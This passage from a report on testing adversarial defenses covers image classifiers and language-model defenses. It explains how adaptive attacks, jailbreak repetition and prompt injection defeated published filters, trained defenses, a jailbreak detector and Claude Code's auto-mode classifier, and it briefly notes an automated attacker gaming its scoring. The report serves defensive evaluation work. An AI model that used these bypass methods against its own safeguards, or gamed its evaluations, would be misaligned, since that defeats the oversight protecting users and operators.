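| Defense | Reported by its developers | After the re-test |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% accuracy | 0.16% |
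| Error-correcting codes | 57% accuracy | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity (ε = 0.01) | 48.4% accuracy | 0% |
| Mixup inference | about 57% accuracy | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training, combined with a classifier | 30% accuracy | 11% |
| The Odds Are Odd, a detector | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% |

Mixup inference added almost nothing to the score of the underlying model, which was 42.5% without it. For the speech detector, Tramèr and colleagues measured how much an attacker had to alter the recording. The median alteration rose only from 41 to 46 units on a scale of 65,536.

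Existing techniques were enough to break these defenses. The ensemble-diversity developers had run PGD for ten steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 50 steps cut it to 20%, 250 steps to 10%, and three attempts per image to 7%. A different kind of attack on the remaining images cut it to 5%, and repeating that attack cut it to zero. Most of the reported robustness therefore came from how the developers had set up PGD.

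The developers of twelve of the thirteen defenses replied to Tramèr and colleagues and confirmed the results. The team chose defenses that each illustrated a different idea, not at random, so the study does not establish what share of all published defenses would fail. But the team reported every defense it had selected, and a later re-test of twelve language-model defenses had a similar outcome.

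### Signs that an attack has failed

Designing an attack for a specific defense takes skill and time. Checking whether an existing attack worked properly is easier, and Athalye and colleagues list several results that should make an evaluator suspicious.

**Accuracy stays above zero when ε is unlimited.** An attacker who may change the picture in any way can replace a truck with a frog, so a working attack should always succeed. Even ε = 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, can turn every picture into the same flat gray. The classifier can give that gray image only one label, so its accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%. The error-correcting-codes paper reported nearly 40% at this setting. It cited the steep drop in accuracy as ε grew as evidence that the gradients were sound.

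If a one-step attack beats one with many steps, the longer search has probably got stuck, because it should do at least as well.

**A black-box attack beats a white-box attack.** A white-box attacker knows the model's inner workings, while a black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see outputs. The extra knowledge can't hurt the attacker, who is free to ignore it. The encoding defense in the 2018 table showed this sign in its developers' own paper, where it scored 80% under their white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples copied from another model.

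**Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient missed.** Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within ε of each image.

It is a warning sign if a larger ε does not help the attacker. Every change allowed at a small ε is also allowed at a larger one, so the attack's success rate should keep rising with ε until it reaches 100%.

If running an attack for more steps keeps lowering accuracy, as it did for ensemble diversity, the attack was stopped too early and the reported accuracy is too high. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend doubling the number of steps to check that nothing changes. But accuracy also stops falling when an attack gets stuck. Croce and Hein found that ordinary PGD levels off after a few steps, often at a poor solution, so a large number of steps is little evidence that an attack is strong. If more steps change nothing,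 the evaluator should try a different kind of attack before trusting the reported accuracy.

A defense can pass all these checks and still have an inflated score. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) ran the five checks on its own defense. Accuracy fell from 76.8% under one-step PGD to 44.8% under forty steps, as it should. Unlimited changes brought accuracy to zero, and random sampling found nothing. Yet a stronger set of attacks reduced accuracy further, to 39.4%. Carlini and colleagues say that their longer checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation, and that some of the strongest defenses fail items on it.

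### A standard attack and a leaderboard

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to remove the tester's choices from the evaluation. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are improved versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth uses random search without gradients, so a defense that makes gradients unreliable is unlikely to stop all four.

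They ran it on 49 models without random components, mostly from recent conference papers. For 48 of them, it gave a lower accuracy than the developers had reported, and for the other it came within 0.03 points. The drop was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. It also changed which methods looked best, as in these results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255.

| Defense | Reported robust accuracy | Under AutoAttack |
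|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation | 68.7% | 36.5% |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 62.5% | 59.5% |
| Feature Scatter | 60.6% | 36.6% |
| Basic adversarial training | 47.0% | 44.0% |

Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter were less robust than basic adversarial training, although they had appeared to be much more robust. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) later found signs of gradient masking in both, including a large gap between their accuracy under a one-step attack and under AutoAttack. Adversarial Interpolation also kept some accuracy when the attack could change images without limit.

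*RobustBench* (2020) introduced a public leaderboard that fixes the dataset, the distance measure and ε, and tests every entry with AutoAttack. Rankings therefore no longer depend on how strong an attack each team chose. The leaderboard excludes designs that AutoAttack can't test reliably, such as models with random components, zero gradients or an optimization loop that runs on each input. *RobustBench* acknowledges that these exclusions could bias the ranking, but puts reliable numbers ahead of a wider choice of defenses. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to many detectors.

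Standard attacks such as AutoAttack are fixed, so developers can see them in advance, train against them and keep whichever design scores best. Some of those designs may only make AutoAttack fail, without being robust to other attacks. Tramèr and colleagues state the general problem as an informal theorem that, for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defense that stops it. A k-Winners-Take-All model kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack but 0.16% under the attack they tailored to that defense.

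An attack tailored to a defense is not always stronger than a standard one. ME-Net is a defense that deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. Tramèr and colleagues' tailored attack reduced the accuracy of its adversarially trained version to 32%, while the standard AutoAttack reduced it to 26.3%, although the two teams may have tested different copies. Either way, both figures are upper bounds on accuracy under attack, so the lower one is the better estimate. Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defenses.

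RobustBench partly allows for this by publishing two numbers for each model. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), these are the model's accuracy under AutoAttack and its best known accuracy, meaning the lowest that any accepted attack has achieved. RobustBench invites outsiders to submit better attacks. The second number is informative only if someone has tried other attacks on the model, because otherwise it equals the first.

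### How epsilon changes the headline

A robust accuracy means little without its ε. Croce and Hein tested one model, JEM-10, at two values of ε. At 8/255, its developers had reported 47.6% robust accuracy, which AutoAttack reduced to 9.9%. At 4/255, AutoAttack reduced the reported 72.6% to 48.0%. A developer could describe the same model as about 48% robust by using a weak attack at the larger ε or a strong attack at the smaller one.

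The accuracy of the defense in *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* fell quickly as the limit on perturbation size rose. Under the same forty-step attack, it was 44.8% at a limit of 8/255, 26.6% at 16/255, 14.7% at 32/255 and 8.1% at 64/255. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation size, extended until the attack always succeeds.

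An ε can also be too large for the test to be meaningful. The paper for one defense in the 2020 re-test reported over 75% accuracy on MNIST against an attacker who could change 55 pixels. Earlier research had found that changing 25 pixels can be enough to make people read a different digit. With changes that large, the original label may no longer be correct, so a high score suggests a faulty test.

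Results also depend on the distance measure used to limit an attack's changes to an image. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten models from the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 and found that the worst-case gap across distance measures averaged 23.5 points. A model trained to resist small changes to every pixel may do poorly against large changes to a few. Real attackers don't have to respect any of these limits, but Carlini and colleagues argue that testing within them is a useful minimum, since a model that fails against restricted changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too.

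### Proofs of robustness

Certified defenses approach the problem from the other side. They come with a mathematical proof that, for a given image, no change within ε can alter the label. The share of images that have such a proof and a correct label is a lower bound:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

When the verified lower bound on a model's robust accuracy is close to the upper bound set by an attack, the true figure is nearly known. For one MNIST model at ε = 0.3, Croce and Hein cite a verified lower bound of 93.32%, and the model's accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. Its true robust accuracy must lie within that 0.64-point range, whatever attacks people invent later. The developers had measured 96.38% with their own attack, which was at least 2.4 points too high.

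A proof of robustness is the strongest evidence available for any defense, and Carlini and colleagues prefer it to attack-based testing where it is feasible. Often it is not, because checking even a modest network can take too much computation. Models designed to make proofs easier also tend to be less robust. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that certified defenses could not yet compete with adversarial training on datasets such as CIFAR-10 when the perturbation limit, ε, was large.

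A proof also covers only the images someone has checked, the chosen distance measure and the chosen ε. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack, which researchers designed against certified defenses. It makes changes that look natural to people but exceed the certified limit, so the proof, though still correct, doesn't apply to the altered images.

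### The position in 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual first test. *VanillaBench* (2026), which studies how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose, takes its models from RobustBench and describes AutoAttack as widely accepted. Scores have improved slowly. The best CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's 2020 table kept 59.5% accuracy at ε = 8/255. A copy of the leaderboard from about 2024 on Carlini's website lists the top model at 71.07%, and lists no stronger attack on it. Under attack, that model still mislabels more than a quarter of the images, including the nearly 7% it gets wrong without any attack.

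Choosing a weaker attack still inflates the result, though by less than in 2020. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested RobustBench models on 1,000 ImageNet photographs at ε = 4/255. For eleven of them, accuracy was between 2.3 and 6.0 points higher under 100-step PGD than under AutoAttack, which reversed some rankings. One model led another by 48.4% to 46.0% under PGD but trailed it by 42.4% to 43.1% under AutoAttack, though a 0.7-point difference on 1,000 images is too small to mean much.

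*Auto-ART* automates some of the checking with a test for masked gradients, which caught 11 of 12 setups already known to have the problem. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be as low as 64%, and the result gives little evidence of how well the test would catch new kinds of masking.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defense combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness well enough for the systems that companies deploy. It reports that adversarial training still resists attacks in tests but scales poorly to large models, lowers ordinary accuracy and does not carry over to other kinds of attack. Certified defenses based on random noise usually guarantee protection only against changes too small for people to see, and need much more computation.

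## Testing language-model defenses with fixed prompts and with adaptive attackers

Programs that need little compute can attack image classifiers better than a person working by hand, but nobody has an equally reliable program for text. An attacker can raise a pixel value slightly and measure the effect, but words can't be adjusted by small amounts, and a minor change of wording can shift a language model's behavior unpredictably. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes automated attacks on text as slow, compute-intensive and hard to tune. One standard attack takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Skilled people often do better by trial and error, but they are expensive to hire and their skill varies.

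Most developers of defenses have therefore taken a shortcut, either replaying a static attack set (a stored list of prompts that worked on earlier models) or running a generic attack program on a small budget without adapting it to the defense. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) found that the developers of several defenses had tested mainly with a single injected prompt. Many developers also use known attacks to build the defense, so a good score on similar attacks may only mean that the defense has learned to recognize them.

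### Twelve defenses re-tested

Nasr and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organizations, attacked twelve published defenses of four kinds.

| Kind of defense | How it works | Attack success rate (ASR) under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra wording marks which text to trust, repeats the user's request or discourages harmful answers | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, above 95%; RPO, 98% |
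| Training | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, 100%; StruQ, 100%; MetaSecAlign, 96% |
| Filtering | A separate classifier screens what the model reads or writes | Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 90% or more; PIGuard, 71% |
| Secret knowledge | A hidden check reveals whether planted text has redirected the model | MELON, 95%; Data Sentinel, over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

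Most of these defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. MetaSecAlign's developers reported 2% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model uses tools to do office tasks while reading text that contains injections. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had rates as low as 1% when Nasr and colleagues ran the benchmark's fixed attacks.

Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, and gave some attacks more information than an ordinary user would have. Against the filters, an automated search had up to 800 tries per scenario and received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each one. In another method, a language model received the methods section of the paper describing the defense, then proposed attacks, received the defended system's responses and learned from its scores. More than 500 people also entered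 a competition with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the model's reasoning and actions but were not told which defense was running, or whether there was one.

Against MELON on one model, the search succeeded in 76% of cases even without knowledge of the defense, and in 95% with it.

Nasr and colleagues warn that their attack success rates are not necessarily comparable across defenses. They followed each defense's original evaluation where they could, so the benchmarks differ, and they chose whichever attack seemed most likely to work. PIGuard's 71% and RPO's 98% come from different attacks on different problems, so they don't show that PIGuard is the better defense.

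The twelve defenses were not a random sample either. The team left out defenses such as CaMeL, which plan the model's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because the attacks were bound to fail against them in most of the chosen scenarios. Such defenses suit fewer tasks, but without them the study can't support the claim that every known defense fails.

### A zero without any defense

The detailed AgentDojo results show how little a fixed attack can reveal. These are the rates for two of the four models under one stored attack template and under the adaptive search.

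| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, stored attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, stored attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
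| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The stored attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defense. A developer who tested PromptGuard on that model using only that attack could have reported a perfect defense success rate, although the adaptive search succeeded exactly as often with PromptGuard as without it.

The choice of model also seems to explain the 1% figure for Spotlighting. That figure matches the result on MetaSecAlign, which its developers had already trained to resist injections. Even without Spotlighting, the stored attack worked on that model only 5% of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the attack's success rate by only two percentage points, so even the fixed test gave little reason to trust it there.

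Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defenses add no robustness, but on GPT-5 Mini their adaptive search succeeded in 47% of cases with Spotlighting and 75% without it. That is a large gap for 80 test cases. They expect a larger search budget to close it, which is plausible, but they didn't test this. As with image classifiers, each of these rates is a minimum for what a better attacker could achieve.

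### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared human competitors with the automated search on the 29 scenarios both attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them, while the competitors collectively succeeded in all of them.

Part of that difference comes from the scoring rule, which counted a scenario as broken if any competitor succeeded. Often hundreds of competitors tried a scenario, while the search was run only once. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, only about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. The comparison shows that the search missed weaknesses that people could find, but not that a typical person is a better attacker.

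Scoring the competition by submissions could also have inflated the reported defense success rate. On one Spotlighting challenge with GPT-5 Mini, under 1% of submissions succeeded, so a developer could have reported a defense success rate above 99%, even though competitors beat every challenge. An average over submissions depends on how many beginners take part and how often they try, neither of which is a property of the defense.

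### Newer results

Studies from 2026 found smaller gaps between fixed and adaptive tests, and some defenses that withstood adaptive attacks. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested seven defenses on two small open models. They took the success rate of the most effective attack against each defense and averaged these rates across the defenses. On one model, the average was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On the other, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

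These figures do not isolate the effect of adaptation. He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on a "vulnerable subset" of 40, because running them on all 420 would have cost too much. Choosing vulnerable cases raises the attack success rate even without adaptation. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 cases would give a cleaner comparison.

He and colleagues also built a defense, RETA, which trains the model to check whether its next action serves the user's request. Each of six adaptive attacks succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases, and the average rates on the two models were 2.92% and 3.75%. If each attack ran on 40 cases, those averages correspond to 7 and 9 successes in 240 trials for each model. An attacker who could try all six attacks on each case would do better than the average, breaking 7 or 9 of the 40 cases (17.5% or 22.5%) if no two successes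 fell on the same case. RETA still did well by the standards of this field, but its developers ran the test, and outsiders may find better attacks.

JBShield, a detector that looks for signs of a jailbreak in a model's internal activity, was first tested with an adaptive attack that was too weak. Its developers reported an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% in some settings, and their tests included a standard attack modified to target the detector. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) tried three successive designs before arriving at an attack that worked consistently. Its ASR averaged 46.2% across five configurations and reached 53.4% in the strongest. They then built a replacement for JBShield and attacked it with full knowledge of how it worked. Their best attempt succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as much computing. So far, only its designers have tested the replacement,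 as was the case with JBShield before this paper.

Some defenses don't need to recognize malicious text. Progent checks each action the model tries to take against rules about what it may do, whatever the model has read. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) found an attack success rate (ASR) of 25.8% with no defense, 4.2% with Progent under a standard attack, and 2.6% with Progent under an attack they designed for it.

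The drop from 4.2% to 2.6% does not show that the defense is stronger, since a real attacker would use the standard attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the wording they chose to fool Progent also made the model less likely to obey the injection. One of their three task groups had an ASR of zero in every condition, even with no defense. Excluding that group and taking the more successful attack in each of the other two gives an ASR of about 7% with Progent, compared with 39% without it.

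Progent held up in this test, but the test was weak because it used only one small model and one handwritten attack. Narisetty and colleagues, who build related security tools, describe the result as preliminary. Fixed rules are plausibly harder to get around than a classifier, because the attacker has to reach the goal through permitted actions or get the rules changed. Fixed rules also don't cover harms that involve no forbidden action, such as when planted text makes the model write a misleading summary.

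### One adaptive attack is not enough

The measured strength of a defense can depend heavily on which adaptive attack the testers choose. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports attacks on a language model protected by a guard model, a second language model that screens prompts and responses. The main attack succeeded on 74% of harmful requests with no defense and on 3% with the guard. A different attack, in which a model rewrote its own prompts, got past the guard on 19% of requests using a thirtieth of the search budget. The defense success rate was therefore 97% against the main attack and 81% against the other.

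They also examined a detector that reads the protected model's internal activity. It separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.93, but blocked none of the prompts the attack had tuned to get past it.

Companies often stack several safeguards, and it is tempting to multiply their separate failure rates. Suppose two filters each let through 20% of attacks. If their failures were unrelated, 4% would pass both. In general, when both filters see the same input, the share that passes both is

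p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates and ρ is the correlation between failures. With ρ = 0.5, the share is 12%, three times the naive estimate. Even the corrected formula does not predict what happens when someone attacks the whole stack, because one filter can change what the next one sees, and the attacker needs an input that passes them all. Wherever Alotaibi and Ahmed had enough data to compare, combining separate measurements gave a lower ASR than attacking the complete system.

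### The Claude Code auto mode case

In August 2026, two kinds of test gave very different rates for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which can run commands on a user's computer. In auto mode, it no longer asks the user to approve each action, and a classifier blocks those that look dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an evaluation the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, and the result was the same for two other Claude models.

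On August 26, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that got Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode to run an attacker's code. He tried three variants five times each. They succeeded three, three and four times, or 10 of 15, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Rehberger called the results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive", as quoted in The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

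Both sets of results can be correct, because they measure different things. Trajectory Labs optimized its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then ran them on newer ones. Every tested model therefore faced unfamiliar attacks, which is reasonable for comparing models but does not estimate what someone could do by working directly against Opus 5 in auto mode. Attacks can be much less effective against a model other than the one they were developed on. The security company Gray Swan reports in *Your AI agent can be compromised* that attacks which broke weaker models in its competition "barely transferred upward".

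The attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a comparable mode of its own coding tool. But they almost never worked on the newer Claude models even without auto mode, succeeding 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The test could therefore show very little about what auto mode added. Observing zero successes also gives only an upper limit on the true rate for those scenarios, as the next section explains.

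In the same article, Anthropic reports a worse result from a test that was closer to adaptive. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, built synthetic attacks to find failures in the classifier itself. The classifier still missed 7% of these attacks after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic warns against expecting this rate in normal use.

Rehberger's attack was also of a different kind. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, agreed with a reader that it wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never obeyed a malicious instruction. The attacker had set up the model's environment so that ordinary-looking steps did harm. An evaluation of prompt injection could miss such an attack entirely, even though it would still harm the user.

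Anthropic told Rehberger that the product was working as designed. According to his paraphrase, quoted by The Next Web, the company described auto mode as a convenience that relies on a "best-effort classifier" and does not guarantee security. Anthropic's own article also says that auto mode does not eliminate risk. Others made broader claims from the zero result. Willison quotes a post by an Anthropic employee suggesting the article should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta", Willison's term for the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. The evaluation supported a much narrower claim about 72 scenarios and attacks tuned for another model.

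Rehberger's rate measures how often one attack worked once he had found it, so it doesn't estimate how often attacks succeed in general. With only 15 runs, the true rate for that attack could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. But one working attack is enough to show that auto mode doesn't stop every attack.

### Knowledge that a model seemed to have lost

Fixed tests have also misled researchers about unlearning, the attempt to remove dangerous or private knowledge from a trained model. A developer can ask the model the same questions before and after unlearning, and count the removal as successful if it no longer answers correctly. But a model can fail a question and still hold the information in its weights. Nasr and colleagues cite six studies from 2024 as evidence that later attacks have repeatedly undone such methods. In one, researchers restored the knowledge by training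 the model further on harmless material, and in another by quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Both attacks require access to the weights or the ability to train the model further. A fixed list of questions may be fair evidence about a model that people can only use through a chat window, but not about one that anyone can download and modify.

### Which attacker the claim is about

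The reply to critics of adaptive testing depends on the threat model, a description of the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and resources.

No attacker has unlimited resources, so a defense that takes great resources to break may be good enough. Nasr and colleagues accept this argument when breaking the defense would take more computing than anyone has, as in cryptography, but not when a cluster of graphics chips could do it in a day. Their search rarely needed all the queries it was allowed. When it succeeded, the median number of queries to the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defense. A threat model that limited attackers to 200 queries would have ruled out very few of those successes.

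The access an attacker is assumed to have is a better reason to doubt the results. A customer of a hosted product usually can't see a filter's confidence score, and someone who plants text on a web page may never learn what a stranger's assistant did with it. But that attacker can often buy the same product and practice on it. A developer who thinks outsiders lack this access should state that assumption and test it, for example by running the attack once with confidence scores and once without.

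Adaptive tests are expensive. He et al. ran theirs on only a tenth of the cases for this reason, and few academic groups can run a competition with hundreds of people. Adaptive tests are also harder to repeat, because the result depends on the attacker's skill and luck. A fixed set is useful for checking that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness. To support a stronger claim, a developer with little money can specify a modest attacker, such as one person with a week and 1,000 queries, publish the log of attempts, and limit the claim to attackers of that kind. Alotaibi and Ahmed's cheaper attack suggests that a test on a small budget need not be weak.

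Filters also have some value even if experts can beat them. Nasr and colleagues agree that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers. In their AgentDojo results, PIGuard cut the stored attack's success rate on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to zero. If the threat model is a person who copies known prompts and gives up when those fail, a current collection of known prompts is the right test. But once someone publishes a prompt that beats the filter, casual attackers can copy it too, so evaluators should date the result and update it regularly.

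### Running an adequate adaptive test

Nasr and colleagues say that an evaluator should try as hard as possible to break a defense, and that the defense should withstand the attempt. The studies above suggest the following procedure.

1. **Write down the threat model before testing.** It should cover the attacker's goals, knowledge of the defense, feedback after each try, and budget. Cover a range of user tasks and attack goals.
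2. **Attack the system without its defense.** If the attacks fail there too, the test can't show what the defense contributes.
3. Run fixed and adaptive attacks on the same cases. Any difference then comes from the attacks, not from the selection of cases.
4. Attack the complete system in the form that users will get, including every filter and any model that helps set the rules.
5. **Use several different kinds of attack,** including people who have read how the defense works. If the claim is about an attacker who can choose among them, count a goal as lost when any of them succeeds.
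6. Repeat each automated attack from a fresh start, and raise the budget until the success rate stops rising. Keep the log of every attempt.
7. **Read the apparent successes.** Nasr and colleagues found that an automated attacker had learned to earn high scores by a trick that said nothing about the defense, so they checked their successful attacks by hand.
8. Let outsiders try. Releasing the code, or giving people an easy way to query the system, exposes the defense to ideas its developers didn't have.

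Several results suggest that the attacks were too weak, even if the testers followed every step:

- The adaptive attack does worse than a stored one, as happened with Progent. The testers should report the higher rate and redesign the attack.
- A cheaper attack finds more failures than the main one.
- Two runs of the same attack succeed on different goals. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a correlation of only 0.62 between repeated runs against an undefended model, so a single run probably misses goals that another would reach.
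- The testers tuned the attacks on a different model or an older version of the defense, and never adjusted them to the one they were testing.
- The developers stopped after their first tailored attack failed, whereas Derya and Sunar kept trying.

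## Counting attempts, and what a zero proves

An attacker who fails can usually try again. A rate measured with one attempt per goal is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can do with 200, and vice versa.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so that one result doesn't change the odds of the next. The same formula then applies as for random flags in anomaly detection:

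chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A 1% chance per attempt becomes 63% after 100 attempts and 87% after 200.

Published results are often well below what this formula predicts. In February 2026, Anthropic released a system card, the report that accompanies a new model, for Claude Opus 4.6. One test used Shade, a Gray Swan program that refines its prompt injections as it goes, on tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen. With extended thinking (reasoning before acting) and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts 86% success after ten attempts and practically 100% after 200. The actual success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards.

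The most likely reason is that some goals are much harder than others. If goal i has its own probability p_i, the expected share of goals achieved after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k over all goals. This is at most 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the average of the p_i. Suppose two systems both have a 10% attack success rate on one attempt. Every goal on the first system has a 10% chance, while on the second, one goal in ten always succeeds and the rest never do. After ten attempts at each goal, the attacker will on average have achieved about 65% of the goals on the first system and 10% on the second.

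The percentages for Opus 4.6 are all consistent with 14 scenarios, the number in Anthropic's later computer-use tests, so 78.6% would be 11 of 14. If attacks could never succeed in three scenarios and had a 22.7% chance per attempt in each of the other 11, the average success rate for one attempt would be 17.8%. The share of scenarios with a successful attack would reach 73% after ten attempts and level off at 78.6%. Many other patterns would fit the two published figures equally well.

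Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 shows the unevenness more directly, because it gives both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The table shows the results with thinking and without added safeguards. The last column applies the formula to the average rate.

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Predicted if all were equally hard |
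|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 27 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 9 |
| Browser use | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | about 40 |

In the computer-use test, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where 7.5% of attempts worked. The other 13 scenarios had none, so the average of 0.54% doesn't match the rate in any scenario.

The formula gives an upper limit only when an attacker keeps making the same kind of attempt. An attacker who learns from failures can exceed it, because later attempts are more likely to succeed. Automated attackers can also become repetitive. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a language model to write attacks and rewarded it only for success. Against an unchanging target, the variety of its attacks fell by half over twelve training updates. Similar attacks are likely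 to fail together, so an eighth attempt would probably add less than the formula suggests. Tava ran each version of the experiment only once, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

### One attempt against 392

Reporting the best of many attempts makes an attack look good. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study in which Huang and colleagues proposed a simple attack on Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The attack sends the same harmful request repeatedly while varying how randomly the model picks its words. It collected eight responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it counted as a success. The attack success rate (ASR), measured as a share of requests, was 0.89. GCG, a rival method that searches for a string of text to add to the request, scored 0.31, but it got only one response per request.

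Huang and colleagues concluded that their attack was more effective, but the extra responses alone could account for the gap. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 responses. GCG produced 500 strings during its search, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would have tried 392 of them. Without such a test, we can't tell from the published figures which attack is better.

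Chouldechova and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 49 responses at every setting. The success rate of single responses stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success rose as the responses became more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests and raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above. These changes roughly canceled out in the average success rate but not over 49 attempts, because a request with a 5% chance per response has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

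Another study had compared 17 jailbreaks, with about 50 attempts each, against plain requests sent once. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 attempts as well. On Llama 2 7B, 83% of the 160 requests succeeded at least once, compared with 88% for the best jailbreak and less than 60% for most of them. The comparison is rough, because the judges differed, some of the requests were barely harmful, and a judge's false positives accumulate over 50 responses. The team also used a very random sampling setting, which users can't select in an ordinary chat window. Still, an attack scored on its best of 50 attempts should at least beat 50 repeats of the plain request.

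Attacks tested with the same requests and judge can still get different numbers of attempts. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran 30 published attacks against ten models with one set of requests and one judge, but left each attack at the settings from its own paper. Some of the methods they cover produce a single prompt, while others generate many candidates and keep the best. The results show what each attack achieves as published, but not which attack is best for a given number of attempts.

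Defenses benefit from the opposite choice, which is to score each query separately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of queries containing planted instructions, up from 96.23% for an earlier model. If every query had the same 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 queries and an 88% chance in 1,000. Against the earlier model, the chance would be 98% in 100 queries. The improvement is large, but the 99.79% figure makes the model sound much safer than it is against an attacker who can keep trying.

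The rate per attempt is the right figure for some threat models. If an attacker plants one instruction on a web page, 10,000 assistants read it, and it works 0.21% of the time, the attacker can expect about 21 victims without retrying. The share of goals achieved after many attempts matters more when the attacker wants something from one particular victim.

### What zero successes prove

When no attack succeeds, the usual 95% upper bound is the success rate at which an unbroken run of failures would have had only a 5% chance. For n independent attempts, it solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

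upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

In the Trajectory Labs test of Claude Code's auto mode, none of 720 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.4%. But they were ten repeats of each of 72 scenarios. If the ten repeats of a scenario always have the same outcome, the test contains only 72 separate results and the bound is about 4.1%.

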